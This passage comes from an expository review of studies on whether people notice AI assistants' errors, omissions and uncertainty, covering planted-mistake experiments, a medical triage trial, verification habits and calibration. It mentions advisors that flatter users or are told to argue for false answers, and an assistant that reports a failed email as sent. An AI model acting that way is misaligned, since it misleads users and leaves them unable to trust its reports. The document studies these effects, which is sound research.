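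All of these labels are hard to verify. The researchers tested each one on ten WildChat conversations and adjusted the instructions until the labelling model agreed with them on all ten. It had agreed on 56% at the first attempt. Because those conversations guided the adjustments, agreement on them is little evidence of how well the model labelled a quarter of a million others.

### Planted mistakes

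In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people answers with known mistakes. Each participant used a chat assistant for three everyday decisions, such as choosing earbuds, renting a flat in Chicago or arranging a dinner for friends. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and a preference the participant could choose. In one scenario, a new door lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could decide whether to install it themselves.

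Each of the assistant's three replies was about 200 words long, with a paragraph on each part. One reply met every requirement. The other two each contained a *constraint violation*, meaning that the reply broke a requirement the user had stated. For example, a reply might recommend a lock that would take two weeks to arrive. The requirements stayed on the screen beside the reply, so participants could find the mistake by comparing the two.

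Half of the participants got the reply straight away. The other half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences, and the reply followed those preferences. Everyone then chose which paragraphs they wanted changed, if any, and wrote what they would ask the assistant.

Without clarifying questions, participants accepted 39% of the flawed replies unchanged and named the planted mistake in 38%. In the remaining 23%, they asked for a change or more information but did not mention the mistake. For instance, they might have asked for a different hotel without noticing that the lunch place was closed. These requests would appear in a log as dissatisfaction, so complaints are also an imperfect sign that users noticed a mistake.

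At the end of the study, the researchers explained the mistakes and asked participants whether they had noticed them. Those who had received no clarifying questions said they had noticed 50% of the mistakes and suspected a problem in another 23%. Some of this may be hindsight, since people can easily believe they noticed a mistake once someone has pointed it out.

The answers still suggest that people often keep quiet about what they notice. Across both groups, participants said they had noticed the mistake in 162 cases. They had named it in 72% of these and kept the flawed paragraph anyway in 24%. Participants who had only suspected a problem kept the paragraph 90% of the time and behaved almost exactly like those who had noticed nothing.

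Mistakes were easier to spot here than in most real chats. The replies were short, the requirements were in view, and participants were told to compare the two. Of the 180 participants, 143 also said that they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI. But they weren't going to buy the lock or live in the flat, and people may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

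### The effect of clarifying questions

Participants who answered clarifying questions accepted more of the flawed replies. The table also separates mistakes on a topic the assistant had asked about from mistakes on the one topic it hadn't asked about.

| | No questions | With questions | Mistake on a topic asked about | Mistake on the other topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the flawed reply unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
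| Kept the flawed paragraph | 57% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the mistake in a request | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
| Later claimed to have noticed it | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

The rise in acceptance from 39% to 52% is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large, but the drop in named mistakes from 38% to 30% is not. Zheng and colleagues can't rule out that clarifying questions have no effect on how often people find a mistake, or that they have a substantial one.

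The comparison between topics is clearer. When the mistake concerned something the assistant had asked about, participants were significantly less likely to name it and significantly more likely to accept the reply. When it concerned the other topic, they did about as well as people who had received no questions. For example, someone who had told the assistant that they would install the lock themselves, and then read a paragraph about doing so, was apparently less inclined to check the delivery date.

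Participants who had answered questions also read the replies for less time before moving on to the evaluation, an average of 55.0 seconds compared with 80.7 in the other group. The difference was almost as large for replies without a mistake (53.3 and 75.5 seconds), so it didn't arise only because people spend longer looking into mistakes they find. Those who had answered questions opened the linked sources for 37% of replies, compared with 46% in the other group, but that difference could be due to chance.

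On seven-point scales, people who had answered questions felt that the assistant understood their requirements better (5.4 compared with 4.9) and felt less need to double-check its plans (5.1 compared with 5.7). Their general trust in the assistant was not measurably higher. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the exchange made a topic feel settled. This matches Clark and Brennan's account of grounding, in which an appropriate response counts as evidence that the listener has understood. The assistant had understood the preference, but this was not evidence that it had respected the requirement.

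Part of the result has a less worrying explanation. Without clarifying questions, the software picked the participant's preferences at random, so many replies recommended something the person didn't want. When the assistant asked questions first, requests for a different option as a matter of taste fell from 19% of all replies to 11%. Participants also accepted more of the correct replies, 76% compared with 61%. The gap in acceptance between correct and flawed replies was therefore about the same in both groups, at 24 and 22 percentage points. Clarifying questions seem to have made people more willing to accept any reply, partly with good reason, rather than worse at telling good replies from bad ones.

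The experiment can't separate the effect of answering questions from the effect of getting a personalized reply. A study could separate them by asking the questions and then ignoring the answers, or by personalizing the reply without asking.

Another limit is that language models wrote the paragraphs in advance, and the software assembled them into answers with exactly one mistake or none. This made the comparison fair but removed the main benefit of clarifying questions, which is that an assistant with better information should make fewer mistakes. If Maya's assistant had asked how she travels, she might have checked its journey times less carefully, but the times would have been right. The experiment shows how people treat the mistakes that remain, but not whether clarifying questions leave them better or worse off overall.

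Participants also sent a fixed opening message and got no reply to their requests for changes. In a real conversation, a second reply might have exposed the mistake or made it harder to notice by adding new material.

### Why gaps are harder to see than false statements

The planted mistakes were all things the assistant wrote, not things it left out. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how often people notice omissions, but their pilot study gives some idea of what affects whether people notice a mistake. Each of its 21 participants saw one reply that broke a stated requirement and another that contradicted its source. Six found the broken requirement, and only one found the factual error.

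The exact rates mean little with so few participants, but the difference makes sense. The requirement was on the screen beside the reply, while finding the factual error meant opening a source and comparing it with a text that seemed plausible. People who caught false statements in Erdal's conversations also had something to compare them with. One knew the court case well enough to recognize a wrong account of it, and another had looked up the passage by Pausanias.

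A gap is harder to notice than either kind of mistake, because it leaves no claim to doubt or look up. To spot it, Maya would have had to remember her dog while reading about rent, travel and parking. The more topics a reply covers, the easier it is to assume that nothing is missing.

Clarifying questions may therefore matter more for noticing gaps than for noticing the mistakes in the experiment. Participants who had answered them reported having fewer requirements and preferences to keep track of (4.9 compared with 5.3 on the seven-point scale). Losing track of a requirement does limited harm when a list of requirements is on the screen. In an ordinary chat, the requirements may be several screens back, and a user who has stopped thinking about one has nothing else to remind them to check for it.

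Rereading the chat helps with only some gaps. It would remind Maya of the dog, but not of the move-in date that nobody mentioned, and it wouldn't reveal that an email had failed if the assistant reported it as sent.

If this reasoning is right, users probably notice gaps less often than they notice mistakes, which participants named in 38% of flawed replies. An experiment could test this directly by giving some readers a reply with a paragraph that breaks a requirement, and others the same reply without that paragraph.

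## Effects on people's decisions

Maya may believe her assistant's recommendation of the flat in Mill Lane but not rent it. If she takes the bus to a viewing, she will notice how long the journey is and can look elsewhere. It therefore helps to distinguish three outcomes. *Acceptance* means believing that an answer is right, and accepting a wrong answer is *overreliance*. A *worse choice* means that the person decides less well than they would have without the flawed answer. *Harm* is the loss that results from the choice, such as a year's rent on a flat where the dog can't live.

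Unlike the participants who accepted planted mistakes about locks and hotels, people in several other experiments had to make decisions on subjects ranging from medical care to investments.

### The Oxford medical trial

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 UK adults what they would do about a medical problem. Each participant read a description of a patient, written as if they were that patient. They then chose one of five levels of care (self-care, a routine GP appointment, urgent primary care, accident and emergency, or an ambulance) and named the medical conditions behind their choice.

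Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right level of care. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) gives two examples, a young man with a severe headache after a night out and a new mother who is constantly breathless and exhausted. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions each description could indicate. The descriptions included irrelevant details about diet, habits and medical history, so participants had to decide what was worth reporting, as they would if they were ill.

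The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used an AI assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home. Most used a search engine or a website they trusted, such as the National Health Service's. Nobody did more than two scenarios, and each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the three models.

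| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

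People without an AI assistant were better at naming a relevant condition. They did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and their odds were 1.76 times those of people with an assistant. One possible reason is that a web page about headaches lists the warning signs together, so a reader may recognize a symptom they wouldn't have thought to mention in a chat.

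The groups did not differ measurably in their choice of care, which is the closest thing in the trial to a real decision. About 43% of all responses were right, compared with 20% for random guessing, and every group tended to underestimate how urgent the problem was. The trial therefore shows that people got little or none of the potential benefit of the models' medical knowledge, but it doesn't show that the assistants led them to worse choices than they would have made otherwise. The potential benefit was also limited, because the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average even when they had the whole scenario.

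The scoring may exaggerate the gap between models and people in naming conditions. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses were not penalized, so listing more conditions improved the chance of being correct. Participants listed 1.33 on average, so a model that listed four or five would have had an advantage unrelated to conversation.

### Where the right answer was lost

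Averaged over the three models, the share of cases in which a relevant condition was identified fell by 26 percentage points between the complete scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 between the conversation and the participant's final answer. Relevant conditions were therefore lost more often after the assistant mentioned them than before.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, chosen at random to cover every combination of model and scenario. In 16, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in seven of those 16, sometimes because the assistant asked, but in the other nine the assistant never got the rest.

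The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, describes one such case. A participant reported an hour of severe stomach pains but didn't say where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones. The article reports that user error seemed to explain about half of the mistakes. The count of 16 in 30 doesn't establish that, since the sample included successful conversations and some participants supplied the missing details later. Bean says that the burden shouldn't fall on users and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions, as doctors do.

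Two participants described symptoms of the same dangerous condition, a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain), to GPT-4o. One reported a "terrible headache", a stiff neck and pain from light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and advised rest in a dark, quiet room. The other reported the same symptoms but added that the headache had come on suddenly and was the worst they had ever had. GPT-4o told that participant to go to the emergency room.

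Bean and colleagues treat this as a model giving opposite advice in response to very similar messages, but the first message left out a medically relevant fact, that the headache started suddenly. GPT-4o could have asked how it started. Instead it assumed the more common and less serious explanation, much as Maya's assistant assumed a car. It did advise seeing a professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse, but someone with bleeding around the brain may not have time to wait.

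Giving the model more information didn't always help. In two of the 30 conversations, the model started with correct suggestions and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more details. In two others, it focused on a single term that had little to do with the problem, such as "Saudi Arabia", and expanded on that.

Even when the assistant named the right condition, the participant had to pick it out. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of those suggestions were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so participants chose barely better than if they had picked from the assistant's suggestions at random. When asked about their decisions, two participants seemed to have judged the assistant as they would a person. One said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

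Some participants handled the assistant well. A few steered the conversation away from the assistant's mistakes, and one seems to have withheld a symptom to check later whether the suggested condition would explain it.

The trial also gives reason for caution about tests that use simulated users, as most of the conversation tests described earlier do. Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right care 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants. They were also unnaturally consistent. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right care or none did. Simulated patients and real participants did well at naming conditions in different scenarios.

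### Do the results still hold?

The participants talked to these models between August and October 2024, so the figures in the table describe older models. An OpenAI spokesperson told the newspaper that the company had since retired the model in the trial, and that current ChatGPT models are about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. Asking more follow-up questions would address one of the failures in the transcripts. But the figure comes from OpenAI's own data, and a model can ask more questions and still miss the important one. In the 2026 tests with simulated patients, GPT-6 Sol still missed more than half of the expected lines of inquiry.

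There seems to be no published repeat of the trial with newer models and human participants. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* tests how well a newer product judges the urgency of care in 60 written cases. The researchers wrote the cases and no patient was involved, so the test corresponds to the "model alone" rows and doesn't measure what people would do with the advice. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026) reports two raters' assessments of the assistants' manner in twelve of the original conversations, with no new participants.

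Newer models may well do better with real people, if only because they ask more questions and make fewer mistakes, but the size of the improvement is unknown. Better medical knowledge wouldn't fix the largest loss in 2024, which came after the assistant had given a correct suggestion.

### When people can check the answer

People who use an AI assistant can usually check its answers with a search engine before acting on them. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested how well this works. The 199 participants were given six factual questions with four options each, along with an answer to each from a chatbot based on GPT-4.1. Three of the six answers were wrong. One question was which non-primate animals were the first to recognize themselves in a mirror, and the chatbot gave either the right answer, bottlenose dolphins, or a wrong one, Asian elephants. Participants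 could question the chatbot further, click a button for a web search or use any other source, and a browser extension recorded the pages they visited.

Checking was largely a personal habit. On ordinary web pages, 82 participants checked all six answers and 63 checked none. Those who trusted chatbots more were less likely to look elsewhere. Whether an answer was right or wrong made no measurable difference to whether people checked it.

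Wrong answers from the chatbot affected participants' decisions even though they had access to other sources. Their odds of choosing the correct option were nearly eight times as high when the chatbot had given the right answer as when it had given a wrong one, after allowing for differences between questions and participants. People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more accurate than those who visited fewer.

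That last result is limited evidence about web searches in general, because Yazan and colleagues picked questions on which sources conflict and took the wrong options from common misleading search results. Someone who looked up the mirror question could easily have found a page that named elephants. Checking a shop's opening hours or the rent of a flat should be more useful.

People who tended to consult other AI tools were more accurate, and the researchers suggest using such tools to verify answers. But a given person did no better on questions where they used these tools more than usual. Perhaps people who consult several AI tools are already better at this kind of task.

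Half of the participants had a chatbot with a warm style, which used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" Their odds of agreeing with a wrong answer were about twice as high as those of participants with a neutral chatbot. Warmth had a significant effect only when the chatbot was wrong, which Yazan and colleagues emphasize, but the estimated effect was almost as large when it was right and narrowly missed significance. Warmth may therefore just make people agree more in general. It also had no measurable effect on how many questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. People who reject a wrong answer can still pick another wrong one, so agreeing less doesn't always lead to a better choice.

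The study is mostly about whether people accept a first answer. About 60% of participants never sent the chatbot a message, so an early error could rarely compound over a conversation.

### Conversations that change a decision

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people talk to an assistant before making a final choice. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about science, probability and logic. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI advisor, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again. The researchers told the advisor which option to argue for. In the first four conversations, the advisor was always right, right half the time or always wrong. The fifth conversation tested how much influence it still had.

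When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers found no reliable difference between the two assistants, even after four conversations in which the second had been wrong every time.

The 48% isn't the share of people who ended up with a wrong answer, because even an advisor with a bad record sometimes argued for the right option in the fifth conversation. The questions were also hard. People averaged 47% on them in an earlier check, slightly worse than guessing, so they had little knowledge to judge the advice by. And an advisor instructed to defend a false answer is different from one that makes an honest mistake. Still, most users of AI assistants are in the same position as the people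 who got no feedback. Maya won't find out about the bus until she travels to Mill Lane, and by then she may have relied on the same assistant for several other decisions.

Jones and colleagues also found that conversations were much more persuasive than the advisor's answer alone. Being right made the advisor more persuasive only with participants who were very confident in their first answer. The successful advisors were often the ones that flattered the participant, although the researchers observed this in the transcripts and did not test it separately.

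An experiment on investment advice comes closer to error compounding. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, had 64 people play investors with particular needs, such as someone who wants steady dividends from well-established companies. An AI advisor first asked questions to work out what the investor wanted, and wrote a profile. Participants then discussed a series of companies with the advisor and rated each one. The researchers compared the resulting ranking with a financial expert's.

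A personalized advisor had the profile from the first stage in its context during the second, so if it had misunderstood the investor, every later conversation started from the same error. Takayanagi and colleagues found that the advisor helped when the profile was accurate, but otherwise had little effect or even steered people towards unsuitable investments. This is consistent with early errors compounding. However, the researchers did not plant the errors, so a participant who had misread their own instructions could have caused both a bad profile and a bad ranking, even if the profile did not affect the ranking.

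The participants were also poor judges of the advice. They trusted an extroverted advisor more than a conscientious one and were more satisfied with it, although its advice was worse.

Trust in an advisor doesn't always change what people do. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants made a real donation decision after talking to an AI chatbot, talking to another person or getting no advice. They rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisors, but donations did not differ between the three groups. Perhaps the advice had little effect because people already know how they feel about giving to charity, whereas few know whether a stiff neck is dangerous. There is also no correct donation, so the experiment can't show whether anyone chose well.

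An assistant can improve decisions on average and still cause some bad ones. *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), which tested a much earlier generation of tools, found that people researching products were faster with AI-based search than with ordinary search. They were about as accurate when the AI's information was reliable, but relied on it too much when it was wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin complaints each worked through 16 cases with a model's help, without knowing that some of its answers or citations were wrong. The help made them more accurate overall, but despite their expertise, they also relied on it when they shouldn't have.

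### What these experiments isolate

Researchers can attribute a bad decision to compounding errors or to an omission only if they vary that factor and keep the rest of the conversation comparable. The experiments that measured decisions in the most detail varied other factors.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Final decision | Effect it can isolate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | AI assistant or usual sources | Level of medical care | Having an assistant at all |
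| Yazan and colleagues | Right or wrong first answer, warm or neutral style | Answer to a factual question | One wrong answer, or the style |
| Jones and colleagues | Advisor's record, feedback | Answer to a reasoning question | Past accuracy and feedback |
| Takayanagi and colleagues | Personalization, personality | Ranking of investments | Personalization or personality |
| Maier and colleagues | AI, human or no advisor | Donation | Having an advisor |

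None of the five studies isolates the effect of error compounding or silent incompleteness. The medical trial measures the combined result of everything in a conversation, including what the patient leaves out, what the assistant gets wrong and what the patient ignores. The transcripts show that omissions occurred, but not how many people would have chosen better care without those omissions.

To test compounding, an experimenter could give many people Maya's requirements and, for half of them, plant the guess about the car in the assistant's first reply. The rest of the conversation would run without interference, and everyone would choose a flat at the end. The experimenter would also need to check whether the later replies got worse, because people's choices might be influenced only by remembering the wrong travel times from the first reply. To test omissions, the experimenter could leave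 the dog out of the final recommendation for half of the participants and keep everything before it the same for everyone.

### From a worse choice to harm

The medical trial couldn't measure harm, because the participants weren't ill. A real patient who wrongly decides to stay at home may change their mind when the pain gets worse, or a relative may call an ambulance. Fear could also make a real patient check more carefully or cling to a reassuring answer.

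*Tailored to you* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people talked with an AI for 20 minutes and later said they had followed its advice on health, careers and relationships. Following advice isn't harmful in itself, and they may have been better off for it.

Even in health, there is little evidence about what people do after a chatbot advises them. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of published research, found that experiments on following a chatbot's medical advice mostly measured what people said they intended to do, and rarely whether they followed the advice or went to a doctor. In those experiments, people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's.

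*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, another review, describes a study that gave ChatGPT-4.0 incomplete questions of the kind patients ask. Experts and laypeople both judged only 31% of its 94 answers correct. The review notes that the study didn't measure misdiagnoses or delayed treatment, so it shows that the answers could mislead people but not that they hurt anyone. To measure harm, researchers would have to follow real patients after the chat and record whether they sought care, how soon, and how they fared compared with similar patients who hadn't asked an assistant.

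## Uncertainty signals, flagged gaps and clarifying questions

In the Oxford trial, GPT-4o suggested a migraine without knowing that the headache had come on suddenly. It could have said that it might be wrong, called migraine only one possibility, explained that a sudden headache would need emergency care, or asked how the headache began. Any of these would have been more open than saying nothing, but some would have helped the user more than others.

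### One answer in four forms

Maya's assistant told her, in effect, "Take Mill Lane. It costs £1,350 a month, is 25 minutes from the hospital and has its own parking space." The assistant could have been open about the missing fact in any of four ways.

| Form | Rewritten answer |
|---|---|
| General doubt | "I could be wrong, but I'd take Mill Lane. It costs £1,350 a month, is 25 minutes from the hospital and has its own parking space." |
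| Marked claim | "I'd take Mill Lane. It costs £1,350 a month, is probably about 25 minutes from the hospital and has its own parking space." |
| Gap statement | "I'd take Mill Lane if you drive, because it's 25 minutes from the hospital by car. You haven't said how you'll travel. The bus takes 55 minutes, so without a car you'd need a different flat." |
| Clarifying question | "Will you drive to work or take the bus?" |

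The general warning gives Maya no reason to check the journey time rather than the rent. Adding "probably" to the journey time points her to the right claim, but she may think the word refers to traffic and allow another five minutes. The driving time may be exact, but it is uncertain whether she will drive.

The gap statement names the missing fact and its effect on the answer, so Maya can decide without sending another message. The clarifying question gets the assistant the fact it needs, but she has to reply before she gets a recommendation.

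General doubt has the advantage that the assistant can express it without knowing what is wrong. The other three forms work only if the assistant has noticed the problem. None of the four answers mentions the dog.

### Calibration

An *uncertainty signal*, such as "probably" or "70% certain", tells the user how far to trust a statement. It should match how often the assistant is right. An assistant is *calibrated* if, at every level of confidence $c$,

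$$P(\text{claim is true} \mid \text{stated confidence}=c)=c.$$

If Maya's assistant marks ten journey times as 70% certain, about seven should be correct. If only four are, the assistant is probably overconfident, though ten claims are too few to be sure. If the errors are independent, a perfectly calibrated assistant would get exactly seven right 27% of the time, and five or fewer about 15%.

A confidence signal has to *discriminate* as well as be calibrated, meaning that correct claims get higher confidence than wrong ones. An assistant that is right 70% of the time would be perfectly calibrated if it marked every claim as 70% certain, but Maya wouldn't know which claims to check.

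Research led by the cognitive scientist Mark Steyvers found that people generally overestimate how accurate language models are (UC Irvine, 2025). Steyvers calls the difference between what models know and what people think they know the *calibration gap*. The paper, *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. Participants rated their confidence in answers that varied in length and in how much doubt they expressed. Their ratings agreed only moderately (the average correlation between pairs of participants was 0.34 to 0.55 in the three experiments), so the same wording can give two readers different impressions.

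Even a perfectly calibrated assistant can hide an omitted requirement. Suppose Maya does drive, and the assistant is 99% certain about the rent and 95% certain that the journey takes under 30 minutes. If the two are independent, the chance that Mill Lane meets both requirements is about 94%. The assistant gives no figure for the dog because it makes no claim about the dog. If half of the landlords whose listings don't mention pets accept them, the chance that the flat meets all three requirements is only about 47%, so it is more likely than not to be unsuitable even though both figures Maya sees are correct.

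Calibration scores cover only the claims an answer contains, so an omission can't lower them. Leaving out a doubtful point can make the rest of the answer look more certain. The assistant would have to start from Maya's requirements rather than its own claims, and report on each requirement, to expose the gap.

### How people read expressions of doubt

People have to judge how likely a claim is from words like "probably". *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024) asked 94 people to assign probabilities to 14 such expressions, using statements that nobody could check so that their own knowledge wouldn't affect their answers. As a group, they gave higher probabilities to more confident expressions.

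When people decide whether to rely on an answer, they may not distinguish finely between degrees of expressed confidence. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that people relied on 96% of answers that began "I am certain it's", 68% with "I'm fairly sure it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 4% with "I'm not 100% sure, maybe it's". Someone who is 95% sure could truthfully say that they aren't 100% sure, but people treated the phrase almost as a reason to reject the answer. The "maybe" could partly explain the 4% figure. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little.

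Numerical confidence levels can also mislead users. In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), some participants answered questions before and after seeing a model's answer and its stated confidence. Their accuracy rose from 62.4% to 69.9%, but their confidence rose more, from 68.5% to 84.5%, so the gap between the two grew from about 6 points to about 15.

Marking uncertainty more precisely doesn't necessarily make people more careful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of showing where an answer was uncertain. People who saw marks on individual tokens (words or parts of words) agreed with the AI more and were more confident in their own answers than people who saw uncertainty marked at the level of relations. The type of marking made little difference to people's confidence in the AI.

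### Does expressing doubt reduce overreliance?

In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) tested general expressions of doubt with 404 people, who each answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers attributed to a fictional search engine, though the researchers had taken them from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were wrong. In two of the groups, half of the answers expressed doubt, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems like..."). All participants could use other sources.

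| Group | Gave the same answer as the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| First-person doubt | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Impersonal doubt | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced people's agreement with the AI and raised their accuracy. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. But neither agreement nor accuracy differed significantly between the two wordings, so the experiment is weak evidence that the first person works better. The evidence is clearer that first-person doubt made people less interested in using the system, with ratings averaging 2.91 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.36 for impersonal doubt.

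The group without AI answers did best, probably because the AI was wrong half the time and the group used its own web searches for 93% of its answers. The results would differ with an assistant that is usually right, because doubt can also lead people to reject correct answers.

Kim and colleagues attached the doubt to answers at random, so it carried no information about which ones were wrong. When the AI was right, first-person doubt lowered participants' accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. When the AI was wrong, it raised accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%. At those rates, first-person doubt raises overall accuracy only if more than about 26% of the doubted answers are wrong. For impersonal doubt, the threshold is about 43%. These figures are rough because they come from an exploratory analysis of small differences, but they show why a warning that helps people use an unreliable assistant could harm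 their accuracy with a reliable one.

Users also can't use a constant warning to decide which answers to check. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 20 of them wrong. If it expresses doubt in 16 of the wrong answers and 16 of the right ones, half of the doubted answers are wrong, compared with about 6% of the others. A user who checks only those 32 doubted answers can catch 16 of the 20 mistakes. If all 100 answers carry the same warning, each is still 20% likely to be wrong, and the user has to check everything or guess which ones to check.

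In *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested a science and maths learning chatbot that always expressed uncertainty. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because the signal was constant, it couldn't show learners which answers were wrong, so they may have just relied on the chatbot less. The researchers suggest making the signal more credible and finding ways to keep learners engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

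The researchers also tested a chatbot that wrote less. Learners were better at detecting its logical errors, although they didn't consult other resources more. This is a reason to keep disclosures short, since a long list of warnings would make the answer harder to check. The study was a quasi-experiment, in which the researchers did not fully control who used which chatbot, so differences between the learners could account for some of the results.

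Learners needed help finding errors. In earlier work by the same team, they had only about a 15% chance of reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News, even though they had a button for reporting problems and received a small payment for using it.

### Friendly answers and buttons for checking

The style of the rest of an answer can also affect whether people doubt it. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and got an answer containing false information. The assistant's style was much more conversational for some participants than for others.

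Participants found the conversational assistant more credible, even when it made absurd claims, such as that ginger can treat cancer better than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). A friendly tone may therefore weaken a warning in the same answer, although the experiment didn't test this directly.

The researchers also varied how participants could check the answer. One group saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Two others had a button for checking whether evidence supported the answer, which one group could click and the other had to click before continuing. A fourth group had no way to check. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button. Nearly half of the participants given the option checked the answer.

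People who choose to click may already be suspicious, so the button may not explain all of the fall in trust. Comparing the required button with no button would avoid this problem, but McVerry doesn't report that comparison separately. Because every answer was wrong, the experiment also can't show whether checking helps people keep trusting correct answers.

*Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search* (Knor, Reiss and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that prompting people to check made them no more likely to do so. The study was a conjoint experiment, in which people judge situations whose features vary at random. People were more likely to check when they already doubted the information, and less likely when it came from highly credible sources. The researchers warn that prompts to check can even make people less critical. Perhaps people take a prompt as a sign that the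 provider has ensured accuracy.

A general warning leaves the user to decide what to check and how. A gap statement such as "the listing doesn't mention pets, so ask the agent" specifies both, which should make it more useful than an icon. None of these experiments compared the two.

### Who can supply the missing fact

Whether the assistant should ask a question or state a gap depends partly on who can find out the answer. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 73 skin cancer patients. While they waited for surgeons to close their wounds, the patients practised a 14-step dressing change on a mock wound. They wore a smartwatch and could ask a voice assistant questions. A researcher controlled the assistant, which couldn't see anything.

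Of the patients' 171 questions, 160 needed a reply. For 67 of those (41.9%), the answer depended on what the patient was holding, what they had already done or how the dressing looked, so knowing the procedure wasn't enough. For example, one patient asked "Is this the tape?", which can't be answered without identifying the object in their hand, even if you know from the instructions that they need tape.

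Bali and colleagues propose choosing between four kinds of reply.

| Situation | Helpful reply to "Is this the tape?" | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant knows that the object is the tape. | It confirms this. | The patient learns nothing about the assistant's limits. |
| The assistant knows what the tape looks like, and the patient can see the object. | It describes the tape. | The patient has to judge. |
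| The assistant doesn't know which object the patient means, but the patient can read the label. | It asks what the label says. | The patient has to answer in the middle of a task. |
| Neither can tell. | It says that it can't confirm and suggests asking at the next visit. | The patient has to manage without an answer for now. |

The second reply resolves the doubt without the assistant learning what the patient is holding. When another patient asked whether a dressing was the right size, a good reply was that it should cover the wound completely, because the patient could then look and decide.

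After the sessions, two researchers, one of them a medical professional, wrote ideal replies to all 171 questions. In 36 replies, they described an object so that the patient could recognize it, and in five they gave a condition for the patient to check. They asked for clarification in only four, which suggests that a question was rarely the best response to a missing fact in this setting.

The same approach would work for Maya's flat. She knows whether she drives, so the assistant can ask her or give both journey times. She doesn't know whether the landlord accepts dogs, so the assistant should tell her to ask the letting agent. The assistant can work out the monthly rent from a weekly figure, so it should do that rather than express doubt. Nobody can tell her what the rent will be in three years. If that matters to her choice, the assistant should say that it can't know.

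The right choice also depends on the person. Maya can probably look up a bus timetable, but an 80-year-old patient with poor eyesight may not be able to tell whether a dressing covers a wound. Bali and colleagues suggest that an assistant could learn from earlier replies what a particular patient can judge. They haven't tested this, or measured whether patients do better with their four kinds of reply.

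To test whether language models would keep to the information they had, the researchers gave all 171 questions to Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Haiku. On average, 68% of replies contained an error when the models had only the conversation. Adding the full procedure reduced this to 63%, and adding a clinical handout as well reduced it to 55%. Some errors were medical mistakes, but roughly a third came from assuming something about the patient's situation, such as confirming that an unseen object was the tape or moving on before the patient had finished a step.

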